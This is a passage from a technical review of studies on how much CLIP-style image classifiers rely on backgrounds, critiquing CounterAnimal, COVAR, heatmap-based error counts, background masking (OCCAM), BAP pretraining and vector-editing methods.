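The paper doesn't clearly state whether 6.23% and 7.26% are percentages of the errors or of all the photos, but they are very probably percentages of the errors. Agarwal and colleagues' conference poster describes background-driven errors as a small fraction "of overall prediction failures", and the look-alike figure of 60.4% must be a percentage of errors because it is higher than the total error rate in either group. A workshop version by Agarwal and colleagues defines the look-alike share as a percentage of only the foreground-driven errors, which would make it about 56% of all errors instead of 60%.

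The choice makes little difference to the argument:

| Per 100 photos | Easy | Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 32.1 | 46.6 | 14.5 |
| Background-driven, if the figures are shares of errors | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Background-driven, if the figures are shares of photos | 6.2 | 7.3 | 1.0 |

By this count, background-driven errors account for at most 1.4 of the 14.5 points, or about a tenth of the gap.

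### What the count leaves out

CCI shows which part of the photo supports the label CLIP chose. It doesn't show what would have changed the answer, and a background can change the answer while contributing only a little of the evidence. In the following invented example, a jaguar stands on open grass. The table splits the photo's similarity to each name into a part from the animal and a part from the grass. (Real similarities don't add up this neatly.)

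| Part of the photo | "Jaguar" | "Cheetah" |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Grass | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.29 | 0.30 |

An error caused by the background can be counted as a confusion between similar animals. In one example, CLIP labels a jaguar on grass "cheetah". The animal supplies 83% of that label's similarity, so the error is classed as foreground-driven, and GPT-4o would call the two cats look-alikes. But the animal alone matches "jaguar" better than "cheetah", and CLIP would answer correctly if the grass added the same 0.04 to the similarity of both names.

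The background can cause CLIP to mistake an animal for one that looks like it. When CLIP chooses among 1,000 names, the closest rivals for an animal are usually similar animals, whatever causes the error. In Wang and colleagues' results, a ViT-L/14 usually still ranks the right name among its top five on a hard background, so a small effect from the background may be enough to change its first choice.

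The count also misses cases where the background helps CLIP, because it covers only errors. Suppose water makes CLIP more likely to answer "flamingo", so that it labels flamingos in water correctly. A flamingo against the sky gets no such help, and CLIP might mistake it for another wading bird because of its shape. That error is foreground-driven, even though CLIP would have recognised the same bird in water. If all 14.5 points came from losing this kind of help, the background-driven share of errors could still be close to zero. Agarwal and colleagues' water ouzel is a correct answer that depends on the background, but they don't report how many of the correct answers in the easy group are like it.

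A fairer version of CCI would apply the same masking to the similarity for the chosen label minus the similarity for the right label. In the jaguar example, the animal would contribute −0.01 to this difference and the grass +0.02, so this version would attribute the error to the grass.

Waterbirds provides a check because its birds are pasted in, so their poses are unrelated to the scene. Ranasinghe and colleagues found that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of the waterbirds on water but only 70.1% of those on land. About 18 points of the 29.9% error rate on land disappear when the background is water, so the background is responsible for more than half of the errors on land. Yet when Agarwal and colleagues applied CCI to Waterbirds photos that CLIP had misclassified, the average attention on the background was only 0.16, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. They present this as a success because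 an older method gave 0.04. The two teams may have used different backbones and prompts, but the mismatch is what one would expect if backgrounds often change CLIP's answer without receiving most of the attention in the heatmap.

Two details of the procedure probably lower the background count further. The first is that Agarwal and colleagues added "foreground objects" to the class name in the GroundedSAM prompt, so that distracting objects, such as a bucket near a polar bear, would not count as background. But the hard background for dung beetles and whiptail lizards is a human hand, which GroundedSAM may well outline as a foreground object.

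The second is the measure of overlap, intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose an animal fills 10% of the photo, and the important region includes the whole animal and twice as much background. The region's IoU is 10/30 = 0.33 with the animal and 20/100 = 0.20 with the background. If the higher value decides, as seems to be the case, the error counts as foreground-driven even though two thirds of the region is background.

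### COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues built a replacement for CounterAnimal called COVAR (Controlled Variants). GPT-4o selected 33 ImageNet classes, including 19 animals and objects such as pretzels, submarines and park benches. Seven of the animals, including the polar bear and the vulture, are also in CounterAnimal. The researchers took 50 ImageNet photos of each class and used an image-editing model, Emu2, to put the animal or object in each photo on the same 20 backgrounds, from a snowy landscape to a cozy living room. This produced 33,000 pictures.

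COVAR also includes 11 altered copies of each picture: four at smaller scales, two from new viewpoints, two mirrored (left to right and top to bottom), one shifted, one cropped and one rotated. With the copies, it has 396,000 pictures.

New backgrounds alone lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by 23.78 points on average, compared with the original photos. Chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes lost little or nothing, while alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels lost more than 50 points. The wrong answers often suited the scene. CLIP tended to label pictures of subjects on railway tracks "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car", though the last two aren't among COVAR's classes. It mistook a barn spider on a beach for a crab.

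Because Emu2 was instructed to leave the object unchanged, COVAR comes closer than CounterAnimal to isolating the background. The 41 participants in the human study gave the edited pictures an average of 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object. But the 23.78-point difference is between edited pictures and real photos. Emu2 may have changed the lighting, blurred the outline or removed fine texture, any of which could lower accuracy while leaving the animal recognisable to people. A control set in which Emu2 redraws each object's usual background would help. If accuracy also fell on those pictures, the editing would be partly responsible for the drop.

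Many of COVAR's combinations are also impossible, such as a great white shark in a farmyard, whereas CounterAnimal's hard photos show animals where they were actually photographed. A large drop in accuracy on COVAR shows that extreme backgrounds can mislead CLIP, but it is less informative about how often the backgrounds in ordinary photos mislead it.

### Testing the count on COVAR

COVAR can also be used to test CCI's error count, because the new backgrounds are known to cause the extra errors, apart from any caused by damage from the editing. CLIP ViT-B/16 recognises 52.2% of the objects on new backgrounds, so it must have recognised about 76% in the original photos. Errors therefore rise from about 24 to almost 48 per 100 pictures.

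CCI labels 15.6% of the errors on the new backgrounds as background-driven, or 7.5 pictures out of every 100. For the original photos, the number would be 2.2 per 100 if the 9.1% share for ImageNet as a whole also holds for these 33 classes. CCI therefore attributes only about 5 of the 24 extra errors per 100 pictures to the background, although the background is the only thing the researchers set out to change.

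If CCI missed the same proportion on CounterAnimal, the background would account for roughly 6 of the 14.5 points instead of 1.4. This estimate is too high to the extent that the editing itself made the pictures harder, because CCI would then have missed less. Even so, "about a tenth" is closer to a lower limit on the background's effect than to a measurement of it.

### Results for 18 models

Agarwal and colleagues ran 18 models on COVAR, including several from SigLIP and SigLIP 2, which are newer models similar to CLIP but trained with a different loss. The table shows ten of the 18. The second and third columns are for pictures in which only the background is new, and the last two are for pictures in which the object is also smaller.

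| Model | Accuracy, new backgrounds (%) | Background-driven share of errors (%) | Accuracy, smaller object (%) | Background-driven share of errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9 | 14.0 | 22.1 | 38.2 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2 | 15.6 | 25.0 | 33.9 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 56.5 | 17.1 | 28.3 | 30.1 |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 50.7 |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp-1B | 55.7 | 14.2 | 27.2 | 30.5 |
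| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 62.2 | 15.7 | 32.6 | 30.2 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7 | 16.9 | 30.1 | 35.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6 | 17.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 |
| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B, larger images | 65.2 | 15.9 | 39.3 | 30.4 |
| ViT-B/32, SigLIP 2 | 54.8 | 36.0 | 25.6 | 45.7 |

The DFN-5B model has the highest accuracy on COVAR and appears to have the smallest drop on CounterAnimal. Otherwise the two tests agree only loosely. Among models trained on LAION-2B, moving from ViT-L/14 to ViT-bigG/14 raises accuracy by almost 11 points on CounterAnimal's hard photos but by only 2 on COVAR's new backgrounds.

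Agarwal and colleagues draw three conclusions about what reduces reliance on the background, and their results support some better than others. They report that increasing model size alone doesn't reduce it. The LAION-2B models support this, since the background-driven share of errors is 16.9% for ViT-L/14 and 17.8% for the larger ViT-bigG/14.

They also credit carefully filtered data such as DataComp-1B. But the DataComp share is only about a point below those for LAION-2B and OpenAI's data among the ViT-L/14 models, and it is almost 10 points above OpenAI's among the ViT-B/32 models.

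Their third conclusion, that smaller patches consistently help, is true for DataComp-1B, where ViT-B/16 has a much lower share than ViT-B/32. For OpenAI's models, ViT-B/16 has a higher share than ViT-B/32 on seven of the eight kinds of picture, and a lower share only when the object is smaller.

These shares have the same weakness as the CounterAnimal shares, because they rely on the same heatmaps. They also depend on how many other errors a model makes. Multiplying each share by the error rate gives the number of background-driven errors per 100 pictures. With new backgrounds, this number is between 5.5 and 10.4 for 17 of the models and 16.3 for the SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32, the only clear outlier.

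None of the 18 models is an ImageNet-trained classifier, so COVAR can't yet help decide whether CLIP models rely on backgrounds more than such classifiers do.

### Pose and size in the CounterAnimal photos

Agarwal and colleagues show flamingos standing in water in the easy group and flamingos in a different pose against the sky in the hard group. They also show bitterns in grass and in trees. They suggest that the pose could explain the errors on flamingos.

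Across all 18 models in COVAR, making the object smaller lowered accuracy by another 25 to 32 points, and changing the viewpoint lowered it by 26 to 34. Mirroring a picture left to right made almost no difference. But the changes in COVAR are more severe than those likely to occur in CounterAnimal. COVAR's smallest objects come from pictures extended to eight times their original size, so an animal that had filled the frame would be about 28 pixels wide, less than two patches of a ViT-B/16. When building CounterAnimal, Wang and colleagues removed photos in which the animal wasn't prominent.

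Nobody seems to have measured the animals' pose or size in the CounterAnimal photos. Agarwal and colleagues list viewpoint and scale among the sources of CLIP's errors in their abstract, but on CounterAnimal they counted only look-alikes and background-driven errors. Their figures give a reason to doubt that size differs much between the easy and hard photos. On COVAR, making the object smaller roughly doubles the share of background-driven errors for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, from 15.6% to 33.9%. If the animals in the hard photos were much smaller, that share should be clearly higher there than in the easy photos, but it is only 7.26% against 6.23%. A difference in pose would not show up this way, because changing the viewpoint hardly affects the share (15.6% to 16.8%).

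Agarwal and colleagues could easily settle the size question by comparing the area the animals cover in the two groups, because they already have an outline of the animal in each photo. Someone would have to label the poses by hand, at least for the animals with the largest drops.

Other evidence suggests that something besides the background makes the hard photos harder. Rubinstein and colleagues still found an 8.5-point gap after giving both groups of photos a plain grey background. Class names can also cause errors that look like background errors. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' examples, CLIP labels a bullfrog "water snake" with its heatmap mostly on the background, perhaps because of the word "water" in the label. *From What to How* lists compound names such as "Egyptian cat" as a recurring source of CLIP's mistakes.

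Wang and colleagues last revised their paper a year before the criticism and don't appear to have replied to it. Agarwal and colleagues published the final version of their paper at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2026, and its abstract repeats the objection that CounterAnimal attributes the whole drop in accuracy to backgrounds. Other researchers still use the original interpretation. *SwordBench*, from May 2026, presents the drop as a sign that CLIP bases its predictions partly on the background rather than the animal.

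## Removing the background and training against it

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the background's effect from heatmaps. Rubinstein and colleagues tested it more directly on CounterAnimal by deleting the background and measuring how much of the accuracy drop remained. Two 2026 studies leave the photos intact and try to remove the background's influence from the image vectors.

### Cutting the animals out

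Rubinstein and colleagues cut the animal out of each photo and had CLIP classify it on plain grey. Their procedure, OCCAM (Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks), needs no training:

1. HQES, a segmentation model, outlines every object in the photo. The researchers discard outlines that are tiny or consist of more than 30 separate pieces. They also discard any that cover at least six of eight points on the picture's edge (the corners and the middles of the sides), because these are probably background.
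2. For each remaining outline, OCCAM paints everything outside it grey, crops the picture to a square around the object and enlarges the square to full size.
3. CLIP classifies every cut-out, and OCCAM keeps the answer for the one most likely to be the animal.

The researchers tried two ways of choosing the cut-out. The first picks the cut-out for which CLIP gives the correct name the highest probability, so it requires knowing that name. The second, which needs no label, runs five CLIP models on each cut-out and picks the cut-out for which their probabilities are least spread out over the names.

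They also tried outlines from FT-Dinosaur, which divides every picture into five regions and fits objects less closely. The table gives the drops in percentage points.

| Model | Outlines | No mask | Mask chosen without the label | Mask chosen with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | HQES | 15.0 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | FT-Dinosaur | 15.0 | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| AlphaCLIP ViT-L/14 | HQES | 17.0 | 16.4 | 15.2 |
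| AlphaCLIP ViT-L/14 | FT-Dinosaur | 17.0 | 17.2 | 15.3 |

With the better outlines, CLIP's drop shrinks by 6.5 points, or a little over two fifths. Using the label to choose the cut-out changes the result by only 0.3 points, though it could give an unfair advantage, since a patch of snow might score highest for "polar bear". In a sample of 100 Waterbirds pictures, this method chose something other than the bird five times.

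AlphaCLIP uses the outline but keeps the background. With HQES outlines and the label, its accuracy rises from 79.0% to 84.4% on the easy photos and from 62.0% to 69.2% on the hard ones. The odds ratio between the groups barely changes (2.3 before, 2.4 after), so by that measure the outline doesn't bring them closer.

Rubinstein and colleagues also ran the grey-background test on the other CLIP models from the original study. The drop in accuracy on the hard photos stayed above 5 points for every model, and it barely changed for the ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B (about 10 points) and a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B (about 6 points). They conclude that spurious backgrounds are a factor but may not be the main reason the hard photos are harder, and that other differences may account for 8 to 10 points of the drop.

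The same procedure works much better on test sets with artificial backgrounds. With CLIP ViT-L/14, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 83.6% to 96.0%. On ImageNet-D pictures in which an image generator put objects in odd places, such as plates in a swimming pool, it raised accuracy from 17.6% to 68.0%. OCCAM can undo a background's effect when the background is the main problem, though a pasted bird is also easier to outline than a ptarmigan in dry grass.

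### What a smaller drop proves

Even if the drop had vanished completely, the background might not be the only cause, because OCCAM also removes nearby objects and differences in size. It enlarges every animal to fill the frame, so a distant flamingo in the sky ends up about as big as a close one in the water. Some of the 6.5 points may therefore come from size. Cropping to the same square but keeping the background would be a useful control.

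A smaller drop also doesn't show whether CLIP got worse on the easy photos or better on the hard ones. Deleting snow removes a clue that helps CLIP recognise polar bears, and deleting grass removes one that may mislead it. Either change narrows the drop, but only removing a misleading clue raises accuracy on the hard photos. For ordinary CLIP, Rubinstein and colleagues report the drop but not the accuracy on each group.

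The remaining 8.5 points may not all come from harder animals either. A cut-out can carry traces of its surroundings, such as leaves across a bird's body or a wading bird's legs that end at the waterline. Segmentation is also likely to fail more often where an animal blends in. A grey cut-out looks unlike most web photos, and if greying lowers accuracy in both groups, the drop can stay the same even though the background no longer has an effect. The unchanged drops for the DataComp-1B and DFN-5B models are therefore only moderate evidence that those models rely little on backgrounds.

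Some of the accuracy drop that remained after deleting the background was predictable, because choosing backgrounds by a model's accuracy also puts photos that are hard for other reasons in the hard group.

Even so, the result agrees fairly well with the correction to Agarwal and colleagues' error count, which put the background's share at most at about 6 of 14.5 points. The two estimates use different backbones and have different weaknesses, but in both, the background accounts for no more than half of the drop.

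### Pretraining on random backgrounds

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* alters the image encoder so that its vectors depend less on the background. The method builds on a measurement. The researchers pasted everyday objects onto random scenes 300,000 times and compared each combined picture's vector with the sum of the vectors for the object alone and the scene alone. For the ViT-B/16 backbone, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.72 for a model trained on ImageNet-1K. For CLIP models, then, it is roughly true that

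vector(bear on snow) ≈ vector(bear) + vector(snow)

up to a change of length. The snow is still present in the vector as a more or less separate part. This doesn't show that CLIP's answers depend on snow more than an ImageNet-trained model's do, but a separate part should be easier to remove.

The method, Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP), has two stages:

1. **Anchors.** The researchers paste one cut-out bird onto ten random scenes, and a frozen copy of the encoder turns the ten pictures into vectors. The average of these, scaled to length 1, is the bird's anchor. The bird's part is the same in all ten, while the scenes average out to a general background that is much the same for every bird.
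2. **Alignment.** They paste the same bird onto new random scenes and train the encoder to produce vectors that point in the anchor's direction. The loss is 1 − cos(vector, anchor).

The pretraining uses scenes from 50 categories and about 5,000 birds from the collection behind Waterbirds, excluding the birds in the Waterbirds validation and test sets. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its vectors for each task.

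On Waterbirds-100%, a classifier on the ordinary CLIP encoder reaches 24.5% worst-group accuracy, and one on the BAP encoder reaches 91.8%. A control encoder, trained to predict the labels of the same pasted pictures, reaches 71.4%, so the anchors help beyond what the extra pictures contribute. However, Waterbirds suits BAP very well because BAP's pretraining pictures are also birds pasted onto photographs of places, and they include the combinations missing from the classifier's training set.

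BAP also destroys much of the encoder's ability to recognize places. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 81% to 1% on ocean scenes and from 93% to 0% on classrooms. The researchers consider this loss acceptable where the background is a nuisance, as in wildlife monitoring. They warn against training the whole encoder further on Waterbirds, because this sharply lowered worst-group accuracy again.

### Two birds with swapped backgrounds

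To test on real photos, the researchers built two tasks from CounterAnimal, ptarmigan against prairie chicken and brambling against bulbul. In training, each bird appears on only one background. For example, ptarmigans appear on snow and prairie chickens on grass, so a classifier can label all of these photos correctly by telling snow from grass. The test set contains photos of the birds on swapped backgrounds, such as ptarmigans on grass, plus 20% of the unswapped photos, which the researchers hold back from training.

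A classifier that used only the background would get every swapped photo wrong and every unswapped one right. With CounterAnimal's average group sizes, it would get about 64 of 327 photos right, or 19%.

The BAP encoders beat the unmodified ones by more than 10 points of worst-group accuracy on both tasks. On bramblings and bulbuls, BAP raised the worst-group accuracy of zero-shot SigLIP 2 from 36.3% to 56.7%. DIAL, which edits the image vectors at test time to remove spurious parts, reached 42.0%. The BAP result is still only 6.7 points above the 50% expected from guessing between the two birds.

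One of the paper's side experiments is more informative about Waterbirds than about BAP. The researchers replaced the anchors with two random vectors, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds, and ran the second stage as before. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100% was still 90.2%. On CounterAnimal, average accuracy was 23.1% for bramblings and bulbuls and 14.7% for ptarmigans and prairie chickens.

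This encoder's scores of 15% to 23% are about what a classifier gets by following the background. The researchers suggest that the encoder had forgotten how to recognise birds outside its training pictures, but forgetting alone would give scores near 50%. A method can therefore score above 90% on pasted birds and leave the shortcut almost intact in real photos.

### Subtracting a background direction

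*SwordBench* tests ways to edit image vectors after the encoder has produced them. The simplest takes the average vector of photos with some feature, subtracts the average of photos without it, and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction v for the feature. Removing the feature from a photo's vector h means subtracting the part that lies along v:

h_new = h − (v · h) v

The benchmark compares 16 methods of finding v on frozen CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 encoders, each with a small trained classifier on top. One of its measures is collateral damage, the accuracy lost on photos that never had the feature, which should be zero. In a test with portraits and DINOv2, the difference of averages lowered accuracy on such photos by 15.3 points, while a direction from a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, lowered it by 0.02 points.

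*SwordBench* treats CounterAnimal's two groups of photos as typical and atypical backgrounds and looks for directions that capture the difference. But no single background is typical of every animal. Polar bears contribute "snow minus grass" to the difference and prairie chickens contribute "grass minus snow", so these would largely cancel in a single direction for all 45 animals. The remainder might be whatever easy photos have in common, such as a clearer view of the animal, and subtracting it would not remove the backgrounds.

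A separate direction for each animal would avoid the cancelling, but CounterAnimal has too few photos per animal. *SwordBench* aims for 500 photos with the feature and 500 without, more than three times as many as CounterAnimal has for the average animal.

CounterAnimal also can't be used to check directly whether a removal worked, because none of its photos comes in two versions that differ only in background. *SwordBench* runs that check on ImageNet photos, to which it adds watermarks or corruptions such as blur.

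### Tuning the prompt for each photo

*Spurious Feature Eraser* (Ma, Zhu et al., 2025) changes the prompt instead of the image vector. For each test photo, its method, SEraser, uses an image of what the model should ignore, such as the background with the animal cut out. It adjusts the vectors for the prompt's opening words until CLIP assigns every class the same probability for that image, then classifies the full photo with the adjusted prompt. The method doesn't change the image or text encoder.

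The test sets were Waterbirds and two sets of generated images with swapped backgrounds, one of camels on grassland and deer in deserts, the other of spiders and crabs. CounterAnimal was not included. The table gives worst-group accuracy for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32.

| Test set | Original photo (%) | Background masked (%) | SEraser (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 40.0 | 51.5 | 65.3 |
| Camels and deer | 66.4 | 87.2 | 91.6 |
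| Spiders and crabs | 42.0 | 90.4 | 94.7 |

SEraser does better than masking the background, so it must do more than cancel the background's influence. Tuning the prompt also shifts the balance between the two labels, and that shift alone can raise worst-group accuracy, as changing the prompt's wording does on Waterbirds.

With a ViT-L/14 and the background masked, Ma and colleagues got 40.8% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, while Rubinstein and colleagues got 96.0%. The two teams masked the images with different tools, but the labels probably matter more. Ma and colleagues had CLIP choose between "waterbird" and "landbird". Rubinstein and colleagues had it choose among species names, which they then sorted into the two kinds. The gap is similar on the original images, where the two teams got 32.9% and 83.6%. Many of CLIP's zero-shot errors on Waterbirds therefore come from the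 two vague labels, regardless of the background.

### Different tests with the same photos

The studies that reuse CounterAnimal changed more than the models, as the table shows.

| Study | Use of the photos | Possible answers | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | testing | 1,000 ImageNet names | drop from easy to hard |
| Rubinstein and colleagues | testing, with and without backgrounds | ImageNet names, apparently all 1,000 | drop from easy to hard |
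| *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* | training and testing | two birds | worst-group accuracy |
| *SwordBench* | finding directions, training and testing | classes the small classifier learned | detection of the feature, collateral damage |

Only Rubinstein and colleagues' figures can be compared directly with the original drops. A worst-group accuracy of 56.7% on two birds can't be converted into a drop over 45 animals. The two-bird tasks also test whether a classifier can learn the right feature from misleading examples, whereas the zero-shot test measures which features CLIP already uses.

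A model trained on the photos also can no longer be tested fairly on the original test. BAP's pretraining avoids this problem because it uses only pasted birds and scenes. The BAP version of CLIP still works with CLIP's text encoder, so it could be evaluated on CounterAnimal's 14 bird classes using the original 1,000-name test, and its drop could be compared directly with those of the 28 CLIP models.
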